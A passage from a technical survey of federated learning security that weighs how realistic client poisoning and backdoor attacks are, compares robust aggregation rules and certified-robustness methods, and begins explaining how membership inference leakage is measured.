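The limits on the malicious share are expert judgements drawn from surveys and a workshop, and nobody has measured them. They rest mostly on economic reasoning. For an app with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about $25 each, they would cost about $2.5 million, and the attacker would also have to pay engineers to keep the malicious code working each time the app changed. The paper points out that the same team could use its access for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

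The experiments used three public datasets. FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, was split among 34,000 simulated clients, CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server picked 50 clients per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. The data-poisoning attacker trained on large numbers of wrongly labelled examples. The model-poisoning attacker computed a harmful update and multiplied it by an enormous number, such as $10^{20}$. With plain averaging and no defence, the paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

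| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning by 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning by 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Earlier papers argued that a single malicious client could prevent plain averaging from converging on a good model, but *Back to the Drawing Board* concluded that even plain averaging is "highly robust" in practice.

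### Is a ten-point loss robust?

The conclusion fits the data-poisoning results much better than the model-poisoning results. On FEMNIST, model poisoning raised the error rate from 16.6% to 26.6%, so the model made 60% more mistakes. When the paper explains why untargeted poisoning matters, it says that even a smaller loss, a fall in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%, would be significant for a production service and could benefit a competitor.

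The results section of the same paper gives different FEMNIST figures, with a loss of about 2 points from model poisoning and about 5 from data poisoning. The first author's dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (Shejwalkar, 2023), repeats them. Data poisoning does more damage in these figures but less in the paper's other FEMNIST figures, so the results do not establish which attack is worse.

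Chance may explain part of the difference. On FEMNIST, 0.01% of the clients is about three. With three malicious clients, there is a 36% chance that the server picks at least one in the first 100 rounds, when the model is still learning, and an 11% chance that it picks none in all 500. If it picks none, the run would show no damage, however strong the attack. On the other two datasets, which have 1,000 and 5,000 clients, 0.01% is less than one client (0.1 and 0.5).

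The paper's metric hides more harm than chance does. It compares the best accuracy the model reaches in any round, with and without the attack. The paper also reports that, under plain averaging, the model stops learning as soon as the server picks one model-poisoning client. Suppose a FEMNIST model has reached 80% accuracy by round 200, when the server picks an attacker. The model may be useless for the remaining 300 rounds, but the metric would record a loss of only 3.4 points. That figure is right for an operator who tests the model after every round and can return to the best version. An operator who releases the final model would release a ruined one whenever the server had picked an attacker, which happens in 89% of runs with three malicious clients.

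The experiments also included few malicious updates. The FEMNIST and CIFAR10 settings each imply an average of 2.5 over the whole run, and the Purchase setting implies 1.25. The paper found that model poisoning did more damage to a plain average when the server picked more clients per round, as the formula for $E$ suggests. These results therefore don't show that plain averaging is safe for a service that picks thousands of phones per round.

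### Limiting the size of updates

The paper makes a stronger case for norm bounding, a simple defence in which the server shrinks any update that is too large. The norm of an update $\Delta$, written $\|\Delta\|_2$, is its length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a limit $\tau$, the server replaces the update with

$$\Delta' = \Delta \times \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|\Delta\|_2}\right)$$

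and then averages as usual. Suppose the limit is 2 and an attacker sends the update (30, 40), which has a length of 50. The server multiplies it by 2/50 and gets (1.2, 1.6). If the round has 50 clients with equal weight, the attacker moves the average by a distance of 0.04. It could not have moved it further by sending $10^{20}$ times as much. The attacker still chooses the direction, but a few malicious clients can no longer outweigh all the honest ones.

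With norm bounding, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any of the three datasets, as long as the malicious share stayed within the paper's practical limits. Even with 1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than one point in most settings. A longer test suggests that small shifts can add up. After 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy under norm bounding had fallen by up to 5 points. It did not fall under two rules that are more elaborate than norm bounding: Multi-Krum, which drops updates far from the others, and trimmed mean, which discards the most extreme values of each parameter. Testing a few known attacks cannot establish how large such shifts can get in the worst case, which requires a proof.

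Norm bounding has practical advantages over the more elaborate rules. It checks each update once, whereas Multi-Krum compares every pair, which takes 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. Some defences also lower accuracy by more than the 3.7 points that the attack might. On CIFAR10 without any attacker, norm bounding matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging and Multi-Krum reached 86.2%, but Krum, which keeps only one client's update, reached 46.9%, about 40 points below plain averaging.

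The paper also recommends limiting how many examples each client can train on. In its main data-poisoning test on FEMNIST, each malicious client trained on 20,000 wrongly labelled images, while the average honest client had about 20. Training on more examples takes more local steps, which produces a larger update. A limit built into the app would constrain an attacker who can only tamper with data, but not one who has broken into the app and writes the update directly.

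Many operators would have to add such protection themselves. Chen and colleagues listed 14 federated learning platforms and simulators from companies and universities and found no security guarantee against poisoning for 11 of them.

### Backdoors in a more realistic simulation

*Back to the Drawing Board* tested only untargeted attacks. Its appendix notes that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite leading defences, although the same method fails as an untargeted attack. A backdoor is easier to plant because it only has to change the model's answers on a few inputs.

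Chen and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of backdoors, using their framework TFLlib. They trained for 2,000 rounds on images (CIFAR10 and FEMNIST) and for 500 rounds each on text (AGNews articles and IMDB film reviews) and tables (Purchase100 shopping records and Texas100 hospital records). Each federation had 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious. The server picked 10 clients per round and combined their updates using FedAvg with no defence.

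Each attack ran in two settings. In the ideal setting, all clients had equal computing power, reliable connections and a similar mix of data, except on FEMNIST, where each client kept its own writers' characters. In the practical setting, the mix of data differed between clients, slower devices did less local training, and some updates never reached the server.

In the ideal setting, several backdoors worked almost every time on many of the datasets. The practical setting gave a much less even picture:

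| Dataset | Result in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Texas100 | EdgeCase, which targets rare inputs, worked at every malicious share. The distributed backdoor, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse |
| Purchase100 | The distributed backdoor did well at one malicious share, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Model replacement mostly failed |
| CIFAR10, AGNews and IMDB | Several backdoors still had high success rates |

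Neurotoxin hides its backdoor in parameters that change little during training, and model replacement enlarges an update until it overwrites the shared model. Attack success rates varied widely between rounds on both image datasets and both tabular datasets, and adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger. Chen and colleagues conclude that idealised tests substantially overstate the risk of poisoning, but backdoors remain a real threat.

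Both conclusions are reasonable for the attacks tested, but the experiment has weaknesses. The paper attributes the difference between the two settings partly to random selection and small shares of malicious clients. But as defined, the settings vary only in how much clients differ from one another, so the experiment can't show how much random selection matters. The paper also excludes enlarged updates as too conspicuous for a practical attacker. Model replacement depends on enlarging updates, so its poor results may reflect that exclusion. Readers can't check this because the paper omits the scaling factors, triggers and target labels.

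The simulated attacker is also much stronger than the one in *Back to the Drawing Board*. In a federation of 100, the smallest possible attacker controls 1% of clients. Over 2,000 rounds, it sends an average of 200 malicious updates, 80 times as many as in the 2021 experiment on FEMNIST. The experiments used no defence, so we cannot tell from them which backdoors would survive norm bounding. The paper also reports no results for untargeted attacks, so it neither confirms nor refutes the 2021 findings.

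Other recent work has not agreed on one realistic attacker either. *FAROS* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes a fixed number of malicious clients in every round, always fewer than the honest ones. With 10 clients per round, that allows up to four attackers. To guarantee four under random selection, an attacker would have to control 94 of 100 clients. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) makes the common assumption that the attacker may control any minority of clients, which means up to 49 of 100. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors, picks clients at random but lets the attacker control 10% of them. *DOPA* (2025) designs a backdoor for a single malicious client.

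### Backdoors on rare inputs

*Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) notes that model replacement can work with a single client, although random client selection makes such attacks harder. *CARVY-FL* (2026) takes a backdoor combined with model replacement as its main threat because it is hard to detect. But norm bounding shrinks the attacker's enlarged update along with the backdoor in it, and Shejwalkar reports that it makes the early attacks of this kind ineffective.

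Rare-input backdoors are harder to stop because they do not need large updates. The attacker collects unusual inputs, gives them a wrong label and trains on them together with normal data, repeatedly pulling its model back to within the permitted distance of the shared model. Few honest clients have similar inputs, so their updates do little to correct the wrong answers.

Shejwalkar tested this on FEMNIST with 3,400 clients, 30 of them in each round, and norm bounding with a limit of 2. The unusual inputs were 660 sevens from a collection of Swedish handwriting. One malicious client labelled half of them as ones, and five honest clients held the other half with correct labels. The malicious client took part in every tenth round, starting at round 1,000 of 1,500. The model eventually classified 88% of the test sevens in this style as ones, with no effect on its ordinary accuracy.

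The malicious client took part on a fixed schedule, not by random selection. *On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2025) calls this pattern fixed-frequency and distinguishes it from a fixed pool of malicious clients that attack whenever the server picks them. With random selection, the server would pick a given client only once in about 113 rounds. To be present in a tenth of all rounds, an attacker would need to control 12 of the 3,400 clients, or 0.35%. That is 35 times the limit that *Back to the Drawing Board* sets for model poisoning, but far below the shares in most backdoor research. The same share would be 3.5 million phones for an app with a billion users and 35 phones for an app with 10,000.

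The 88% is also a peak, because Shejwalkar chose the round in which the backdoor was strongest. In a separate test on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and no defence, a rare-input backdoor had an average success rate of 77.3% with 2% malicious clients and 94.0% with 10%.

Personalisation, in which each client trains the finished model a little further on its own data, removed most of the FEMNIST backdoor, reducing its success rate to between 15% and 20%. But the client in this test had 50 correctly labelled Swedish sevens to learn from. The test does not show how well personalisation would protect a client that had none.

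### The price of a malicious client

Most of these limits on the attacker assume that every malicious client is a real device that someone has compromised, but an attacker may be able to create fake clients instead. *Fake or Compromised?* finds that studies of compromised clients usually assume they make up less than 1% of the federation, while studies of fake clients assume more than 10%.

Fake clients are cheap because one computer can run many emulated phones, and the attacker fully controls each one without having to get past security software. The paper's cost estimates come to $1 per fake client and $100 per compromised one. In the experiment described earlier, each point of accuracy lost cost the attacker about $124 with fake clients and about $5,600 with compromised ones.

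A fake client has no training data, but it can do harm without any. In the attack that the paper uses, the attacker picks a random, useless model $\theta'$, and in each round every fake client sends

$$\lambda\,(\theta' - \theta^t)$$

where $\theta^t$ is the current shared model and $\lambda$ a large number. Suppose a model has one parameter, now at 2, and the useless model has it at −1. With $\lambda = 10$, each fake client asks for a change of −30. All of them pull towards the same useless model in every round, so their efforts add up. An attacker who also controls a few real clients could do better. The paper proposes a hybrid attack that trains an image generator on the real clients' data, and uses the generated images to craft more damaging updates for the fake clients.

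To make up a share $s$ of a federation with $N$ genuine clients, an attacker needs

$$F = \frac{s}{1-s}\,N$$

fake ones. A 10% share takes 112 fake clients in a federation of 1,000, at a cost of 112 dollars. For an app with a billion users, it takes 111 million, and the operator would probably notice them. The danger is therefore greatest for small and medium-sized federations that anyone can join.

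The damage also depends on whether the operator can tell real clients from fake ones. *Fake or Compromised?* argues that Google's Gboard and Apple's Siri are protected well enough to keep out large numbers of fake clients, but that apps built on third-party software may not be. If a model were trained on a social network's users, the network's existing fake accounts would be among the clients, and an attacker could rent hijacked cameras and routers to join a federation of such devices. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that production systems already keep fake clients out, and says that an operator with millions of fake accounts should fix that before deploying federated learning. Its reassuring results therefore don't apply to operators who can't verify their clients.

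### When there are only a few clients

A federation of organisations, where every client takes part in every round, lacks the protection that comes from large numbers of clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* simulated organisations that train on data from many people, a few of whom supply poisoned records. The poisoning still had a negligible effect, even with plain averaging, because honest records far outnumbered poisoned ones.

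The paper did not test model poisoning by an organisation. It argues that such an attack is impractical because banks and hospitals are bound by contracts, use professionally maintained software and face criminal liability. Those reasons concern how likely an attack is, so they don't show how much harm one member could do if it turned malicious or lost control of its systems.

In a simulation from Shejwalkar's dissertation, 300 FEMNIST clients took part in every round, and 20% of them were malicious. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 15.4% with norm bounding, 19.0% with trimmed mean and 25.7% with Multi-Krum. Further training on each client's own data raised accuracy to about 60%, but the clients achieved the same by training alone, so they would have gained nothing from joining the federation.

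In a consortium of five hospitals with equal weight, one hospital is 20% of the clients. All three defences failed at that share in the simulation, including norm bounding, which had worked well when one client in a thousand was malicious. The simulation had 60 malicious clients acting together, so its numbers may not carry over exactly to a single hospital.

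## Can the damage from malicious clients be bounded in advance?

Researchers have proved two kinds of bound on the damage, each valid while the number of malicious clients stays below a stated limit. One caps how far these clients can shift the combined update, and the other gives the number of predictions they cannot change.

### Why one client can move an average anywhere

Client A in the three-client example reached its target by exaggerating its update. More generally, if $n$ clients have equal weight and the honest ones send $x_1, \dots, x_{n-1}$, an attacker can make the average $z$ by sending

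$$x_n = nz - (x_1 + \dots + x_{n-1})$$

An attacker can push the average as far as it likes, even if it guesses the other clients' updates badly, because nothing limits the size of its own update, $x_n$. Weighting the updates unequally doesn't prevent this. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no rule based on a weighted sum of the updates withstands even one malicious client.

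The breakdown point of an aggregation rule is the smallest share of malicious clients that can push its result arbitrarily far from the honest one. For a plain average over $n$ clients it is $1/n$, since one malicious client is enough. No rule can do better than one half, because if half the clients send one value and half send another, the server can't determine which half is honest.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

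Three well-known rules can withstand any number of malicious clients below half. The median takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ largest and $f$ smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients the server expects. Krum compares whole updates. For each update, it adds up the squared distances to the $n-f$ nearest updates (counting the update itself), then keeps the update with the smallest total.

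Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter. Two are malicious, and the five honest ones send 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.9, which average 1.5.

| Rule | Both attackers send 100 | Both attackers send 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.6 | 1.36 |
| Median | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean ($f = 2$) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Krum ($f = 2$) | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The median stays between 1.1 and 1.3 and the trimmed mean between 1.1 and 1.8, whatever the attackers send. But when the attackers send 1.0, all three robust rules give results further from 1.5 than the plain average does, because they treat the honest client with unusual data as the outlier.

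*Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) covers attackers who can only change labels. It proves that when clients' data differ enough, the error of plain averaging is within a constant factor of the best possible. In its experiments, robust aggregation rules do not always beat plain averaging.

### A common measure of robustness

To compare such rules, Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a coefficient called $\kappa$ (kappa). A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any updates and any group $S$ of $n-f$ clients,

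$$\left\| F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \left\| x_i - \bar{x}_S \right\|^2$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the group's average. The condition has to hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. It means that the squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates.

In the seven-client example the honest variance is 0.5. The proven coefficient for the trimmed mean is

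$$\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right) \approx 6.7$$

so its error can't exceed $\sqrt{6.7 \times 0.5} \approx 1.8$. The true worst case for these clients is 0.4. The bound is loose here because it has to cover every possible set of honest updates.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, which is two thirds for seven clients when two are malicious. To see why, suppose five clients send 0 and two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the honest updates have zero variance, so the rule must return 0. But those two might be honest, and two of the clients that sent 0 might be malicious. The honest updates would then be 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.4 and a variance of 0.24. The rule receives the same seven numbers and still returns 0, so its squared error is 0.16, two thirds of the variance.

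Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, tightened the bounds for Krum and gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust at all, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, their formulas and those in *Fixing by Mixing* give these ranges:

| Rule | $\kappa$ is at least | $\kappa$ is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 0.125 (the limit for any rule) | 0.84 |
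| Multi-Krum | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median | 1.0 | 5.1 |
| Krum | 1.2 | 6.6 |

The trimmed mean is therefore provably better in the worst case than the median or Krum, but whether it is better than Multi-Krum is not yet known. Norm bounding, which did so well in the 2021 experiments, has no finite $\kappa$, because an attacker can still shift the average slightly when all honest clients send the same update and their variance is zero.

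### From one round to a whole training run

A small $\kappa$ also limits the error at the end of training. Let $\mathcal{L}_H$ be the honest clients' average loss, and let $G^2$ be an upper limit on the variance of their gradients. If the server uses an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule for $T$ rounds, Allouah and colleagues prove that the model it selects, $\hat\theta$, satisfies

$$\left\| \nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\hat\theta) \right\|^2 \;\le\; 4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\left(\mathcal{L}_H(\theta_0) - \mathcal{L}^*\right)}{T}$$

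where $L$ measures how quickly the gradients can change, $\theta_0$ is the starting model and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The second term shrinks as training goes on, but the first does not. With the trimmed mean and 10 malicious clients in 100, the first term is about $3.4\,G^2$.

The left side is the squared slope of the loss, which is zero when no small change to the model would reduce the loss. An operator can't convert it into points of accuracy. The theorem also assumes that every client sends a full gradient in every round, as in FedSGD without client selection.

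A rule with a better proven bound can still perform worse under attack. The same paper proposes nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its $n-f$ nearest updates before the server applies another rule. The authors tested it on MNIST handwritten digits with 17 clients, four of them malicious, and very uneven data. For each rule they ran five attacks and recorded the best accuracy the model reached during training. Under the most damaging attack, the trimmed mean reached 27%, the median 19% and Krum 10%, which is no better than guessing. With mixing they reached 79%, 75% and 70%, compared with 98% for plain averaging without an attack. But mixing weakens the guarantee for the trimmed mean in this set-up, raising the proven $\kappa$ from 3.9 to 11.9, so an operator who chose by the guarantee alone would have picked the far less accurate version.

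The server must also guess $f$. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* that guessing too low can make the error arbitrarily large. If a trimmed mean removes the 10 highest of 100 values and 11 attackers send enormous ones, one remains and can shift the average by any amount. Guessing too high is also harmful because it raises the lower bound on $\kappa$. If the server prepares for $\hat f$ attackers and there are $f$, then $\kappa$ is at least $\hat f/(n-f-\hat f)$. With 100 clients and no attackers, this bound is 0.11 if the server prepares for 10 attackers and 0.67 if it prepares for 40.

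Random selection makes it harder to guess a limit on the number of malicious clients per round, because the limit has to hold in every round. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks 10 per round. On average, one of the 10 picked is malicious, but about 6% of rounds include three or more. If the server prepares for four, the trimmed mean drops the four highest and four lowest values and averages only the remaining two. Even then, the chance that at least one of 500 rounds includes five or more attackers is more than one in four.

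### The error that no rule can remove

No training method can eliminate the error represented by the term $4\kappa G^2$. If a method guarantees a squared gradient of at most $\varepsilon$ for every collection of smooth losses whose honest gradients have a variance of at most $G^2$, then $\varepsilon$ must be at least a constant times $(f/n)\,G^2$. *Fixing by Mixing* attributes the original proof to *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020).

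The reason is the same confusion as in the example with five zeros and two ones. Suppose each number is the parameter value that best fits one client's data, and each client's loss is the squared distance from its value. The best model for the honest clients is either 0 or 0.4, depending on which clients are honest, so any answer is off by at least 0.2 in one of the two cases. Neither more training nor better detection can remove this error, because the malicious clients send exactly what honest clients with such data would send.

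A fixed limit $G^2$ is unrealistic even for simple models. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example from least-squares regression in which one client's gradient is $\theta$ and the other's is 0. Their variance, $\theta^2/4$, grows without limit as $\theta$ does. The authors therefore let the variance grow with the overall gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla \mathcal{L}_H(\theta)\|^2$. Let $\delta = f/n$ be the malicious share. For smooth losses with curvature of at least $\mu > 0$, they prove that a method can guarantee a final loss within $\varepsilon$ of the honest minimum only if

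$$\delta < \frac{1}{2 + B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \frac{\delta\, G^2}{8\mu\,\bigl(1 - (2 + B^2)\,\delta\bigr)}$$

Differences between clients therefore lower the breakdown point itself. It is one half when $B = 0$, a quarter when $B^2 = 2$ and a tenth when $B^2 = 8$. These are worst cases over all federations with the same $G$ and $B$, and a particular federation may do better. An operator can't measure $G$ and $B$ directly, because that requires knowing which clients are honest.

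Two papers examine how $\kappa$ and heterogeneity combine. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) shows that, in federated regression, $\kappa$ amplifies both the error from differences between honest clients and the error from limited data. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) proves a matching lower bound by constructing a rule that meets the definition but steers training towards the wrong model. $\kappa$ alone therefore guarantees little, though a well-designed rule with the same $\kappa$ could do better.

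### Predictions that malicious clients cannot change

Certified accuracy reflects which of the model's answers could change, while limits on the model's parameters do not. For $m$ malicious clients, it is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose classification provably stays the same no matter what up to $m$ clients do.

*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) bounds the damage from malicious clients by voting. In the simpler of its two versions, the server hashes each client's user ID to sort the clients into $N$ separate groups and trains one model per group. The models then vote on each input. A malicious client belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote.

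Suppose 100 models vote on an image, and 70 choose "cat", 20 choose "dog" and 10 choose other labels. In the worst case, each malicious client turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote. With 24 of them the count is 46 to 44 and "cat" still wins. With 25 it is 45 to 45, and the result depends on the tie-break, which favours the label that comes first in the list of classes. In general, if the winning label $y$ has $n_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $n_z$, the prediction survives

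$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{n_y - n_z - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

malicious clients, where $t$ is 1 if the tie-break favours $z$ and 0 otherwise. Certified accuracy at $m$ is the share of test inputs that are correct and have an $m^*$ of at least $m$.

On MNIST with 1,000 clients and 500 groups, FLCert has a certified accuracy of 81% against 100 malicious clients. That falls to 74% when clients hold different mixes of digits. An earlier version, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), reached 88%, but against only 20 malicious clients. A single model trained by plain averaging has a certified accuracy of zero against even one malicious client, because that client could change every prediction.

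*CARVY-FL* improves the grouping for clients with very different data. In its MNIST test, each of 100 clients held 50 images of only two digits, so a random group of about five clients could lack some digits entirely. CARVY-FL uses each client's first update to estimate which clients have similar data, then spreads similar clients across 20 groups. Certified accuracy stayed above 80% with up to five malicious clients, compared with two for FLCert's random groups.

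However, the certificate does not account for every effect of a malicious client falsifying its first update. The paper acknowledges that a false update may affect which group the server puts that client in, and its calculation allows for any placement. But the false update might also move honest clients between groups. One attacker could then affect several models, and the rule of one vote per attacker would no longer hold.

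### Certificates based on noise

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, certify a single shared model against backdoors. After each round the server shrinks the model's parameters if they are too large and adds random noise. At the end it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model, which vote on each input. The noise blurs the difference between a model trained with the backdoor and one trained without it. (Differential privacy also relies on noise, but usually needs more.)

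The certificate gives each prediction a radius, and the prediction can't change if the attackers altered their training examples by less than that radius. The radius grows with the noise and the margin of the vote. It shrinks when there are more attackers, when they poison a larger share of their examples, or when they scale up their updates more.

The proof makes strong assumptions. All the attackers must attack together in a single round and behave honestly afterwards, and the loss must be convex (bowl-shaped), which is true of the logistic regression models in the experiments but not of neural networks. Cao and colleagues point out that one client can break the guarantee by changing its data more than the radius allows, so they give CRFL a certified accuracy of zero against one malicious client. This is a fair comparison with FLCert, which covers any attack, but some attacks on CRFL may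 still fail. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) reports larger radii and higher accuracy than CRFL in tests with 10 and 20 clients.

### What the guarantees cost

*Back to the Drawing Board* compared the accuracy of these methods on CIFAR10 with 1,000 clients and no attacker.

| Method | Accuracy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
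| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 13.4% |
| Median | 84.2% | 15.8% |
| Ensemble certification (voting) | 74.2% | 25.8% |
| CRFL | 64.1% | 35.9% |

Voting nearly doubles the error rate because each model learns from only a few clients. An operator would have to accept those extra errors all the time to guard against attacks that lower the accuracy of plain averaging by less than four points on the same dataset. CRFL lowers accuracy even more, and its guarantee doesn't hold here because the proof requires a convex loss and the CIFAR10 model was a neural network.

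Voting also scales badly, because the server needs at least $2m$ groups to tolerate $m$ malicious clients, even if every model agrees. An app with a billion users, of which 0.01% are malicious, would need at least 200,000 models. In a consortium of five hospitals, five groups could outvote two malicious hospitals, but each model would learn from a single hospital, which defeats the purpose of training together.

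### Harm outside the guarantee

A certificate for $m$ malicious clients does not cover $m+1$. This matters most where fake clients are cheap. FLCert's 81% holds against 100 malicious clients, and at an estimated one dollar per fake client, an attacker could exceed that number for 101 dollars.

Certified accuracy is also an average over a test set. An attacker who targets one rare kind of input needs to overcome only the vote margin on those inputs, which may be small because few clients have similar data. An operator worried about such a backdoor should calculate certified accuracy separately for those inputs.

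The certificates don't cover harms that involve no wrong classification. A free-rider in a voting system can still collect its reward, and a client can still inflate its contribution score. The certificates also don't directly cover a chatbot that writes harmful answers, because free text has no fixed set of labels to vote on.

Voting can also make it easier for clients to recover each other's updates. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, a typical group has two members. If the server averages their updates and returns the new model, each member can subtract its own contribution and recover the other's update exactly, even with secure aggregation.

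## How is leakage of membership and personal attributes measured?

Membership inference means deciding whether a given record, person or client was part of the training data. An attacker may be able to do this using only the finished model, without seeing any other client's updates. Learning that someone is in the data can reveal private information when people were included because of a trait, such as an illness. *An Efficient Gradient-Based Inference Attack for Federated Learning* (Montaña-Fernández and Ortega-Fernandez, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on people with and without cancer. About 0.6% of people in Spain receive a cancer diagnosis in a given year. If half the people in the training data have cancer, an attacker who learns that someone is in the data can raise its estimate of that person's chance of having cancer from 0.6% to 50%.

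### The membership game

Researchers describe membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training data (a member) or one from the same population that was not used in training (a non-member). The attacker examines the model and answers "in" or "out". In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) treat this as a statistical test, assuming "out" unless the evidence points to "in".

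Most attacks give each record a score and answer "in" if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack correctly calls "in", and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls "in":

$$\text{TPR} = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{member}) \qquad \text{FPR} = P(\text{score} > \tau \mid \text{non-member})$$

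The attacker's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate (TPR − FPR), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. In the coin-flip game, accuracy is (1 + advantage) / 2. The area under the curve of TPR against FPR (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

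Suppose three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The member scores higher in seven of the nine member/non-member pairs, so the AUC is 0.78. With a threshold of 0.5, the TPR is 2/3, the FPR is 1/3 and the advantage is 1/3. With a threshold of 0.8, the attacker finds only one member but mislabels no non-members.

The simplest membership score is the model's loss on the record, which is usually lower for training data than for new data. But some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. LiRA, the attack introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021), corrects for this. The attacker trains shadow models, some with the record and some without, and calculates which group the target model resembles more.

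### Why an average can hide a few exposed people

Two hypothetical attacks are each tested on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. Attack A labels 100 members and one non-member as members. Attack B labels 550 members and 450 non-members as members. Their advantages are almost the same, at 9.9 and 10 percentage points, and both have an accuracy of about 55%. But 99% of the people A labels as members really are members, compared with 55% for B, so A exposes 100 people almost beyond doubt, while B reveals very little about anyone.

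*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* therefore argues for measuring the TPR at a low FPR. At an FPR of 0.1%, attack A has a TPR of 10%. The choice of metric also mattered in *ImpMIA* (2025), where the paper's own attack and a rival attack, GradNorm, both had an AUC of about 0.81 on a set of small photographs, but GradNorm failed at low FPRs. Some federated studies still rely on averages. *Res-MIA* (2026) judges its attack mainly by AUC. It also reports the FPR at a TPR of 80%, which is relevant to an attacker who wants to find most members and tolerates many mistakes.

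Even the TPR at a low FPR is usually an average over records. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) instead sets a separate threshold for each record, so that the attack wrongly labels that record a member in at most 0.1% of training runs. Jälkö and colleagues report that the TPR for a single record then reached 99.9%, while the average was 4%. The average can also fall without anyone becoming safer. An attack that always finds 40 of 1,000 members and never finds the rest has an average TPR of 4%. Adding 1,000 members that it never finds lowers the average to 2% but leaves the original 40 just as exposed.

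Measuring leakage separately for each record requires training many models. At an FPR of 0.1%, a tester expects one false alarm per thousand models trained without the record, and so needs several thousand models for a reliable figure. Testers usually pool the scores of many records and apply one threshold to all of them. Jälkö and colleagues show that the FPR then differs from record to record, and this can change which of two training methods looks more private.

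They also found that a common way of training shadow models makes members seem easier to tell from non-members than they are. Testers often train each model on a random half of the same fixed dataset. The halves overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on fresh data would. In the simplest case, this cuts the variance of the scores in half and raises an attack's measured AUC from its true value of 0.84 to 0.92.

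### How often is an accusation right?

Half the records in the coin-flip game are members, but a real attacker may have a long list of candidates of whom very few are. If $\pi$ is the share of candidates who are members, the share of accusations that are correct, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}$$

Suppose an attack with a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 0.1% runs on 100,000 candidates, of whom 1% are members. It correctly accuses 100 of the 1,000 members and wrongly accuses 99 of the 99,000 non-members, so its precision, the share of accusations that are right, is about 50%. Precision would be 99% in the coin-flip game, where half of the candidates are members, and about 9% if only 0.1% were members. Any report of precision therefore needs to state the share of members in the test. *Membership Inference Attacks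 with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) gives attackers a method that keeps the share of wrong accusations mostly below a chosen limit.

Measuring a low FPR also requires many non-members. In *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026), de Carvalho Bertoli attacked models from a NIST red-team exercise in which four clients held genetic data on soybean plants. On one client's unprotected model, a simplified version of LiRA found 12 of 13 members, a TPR of 92% (95% confidence interval: 64% to almost 100%), with at most one false alarm among 103 non-members. A single false alarm among 103 non-members is an FPR of 0.97%, so this test could not measure an FPR of 0.1%.

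### Records, people and clients

"Membership" can refer to three different units in a federation:

| Unit | What the attacker wants to know |
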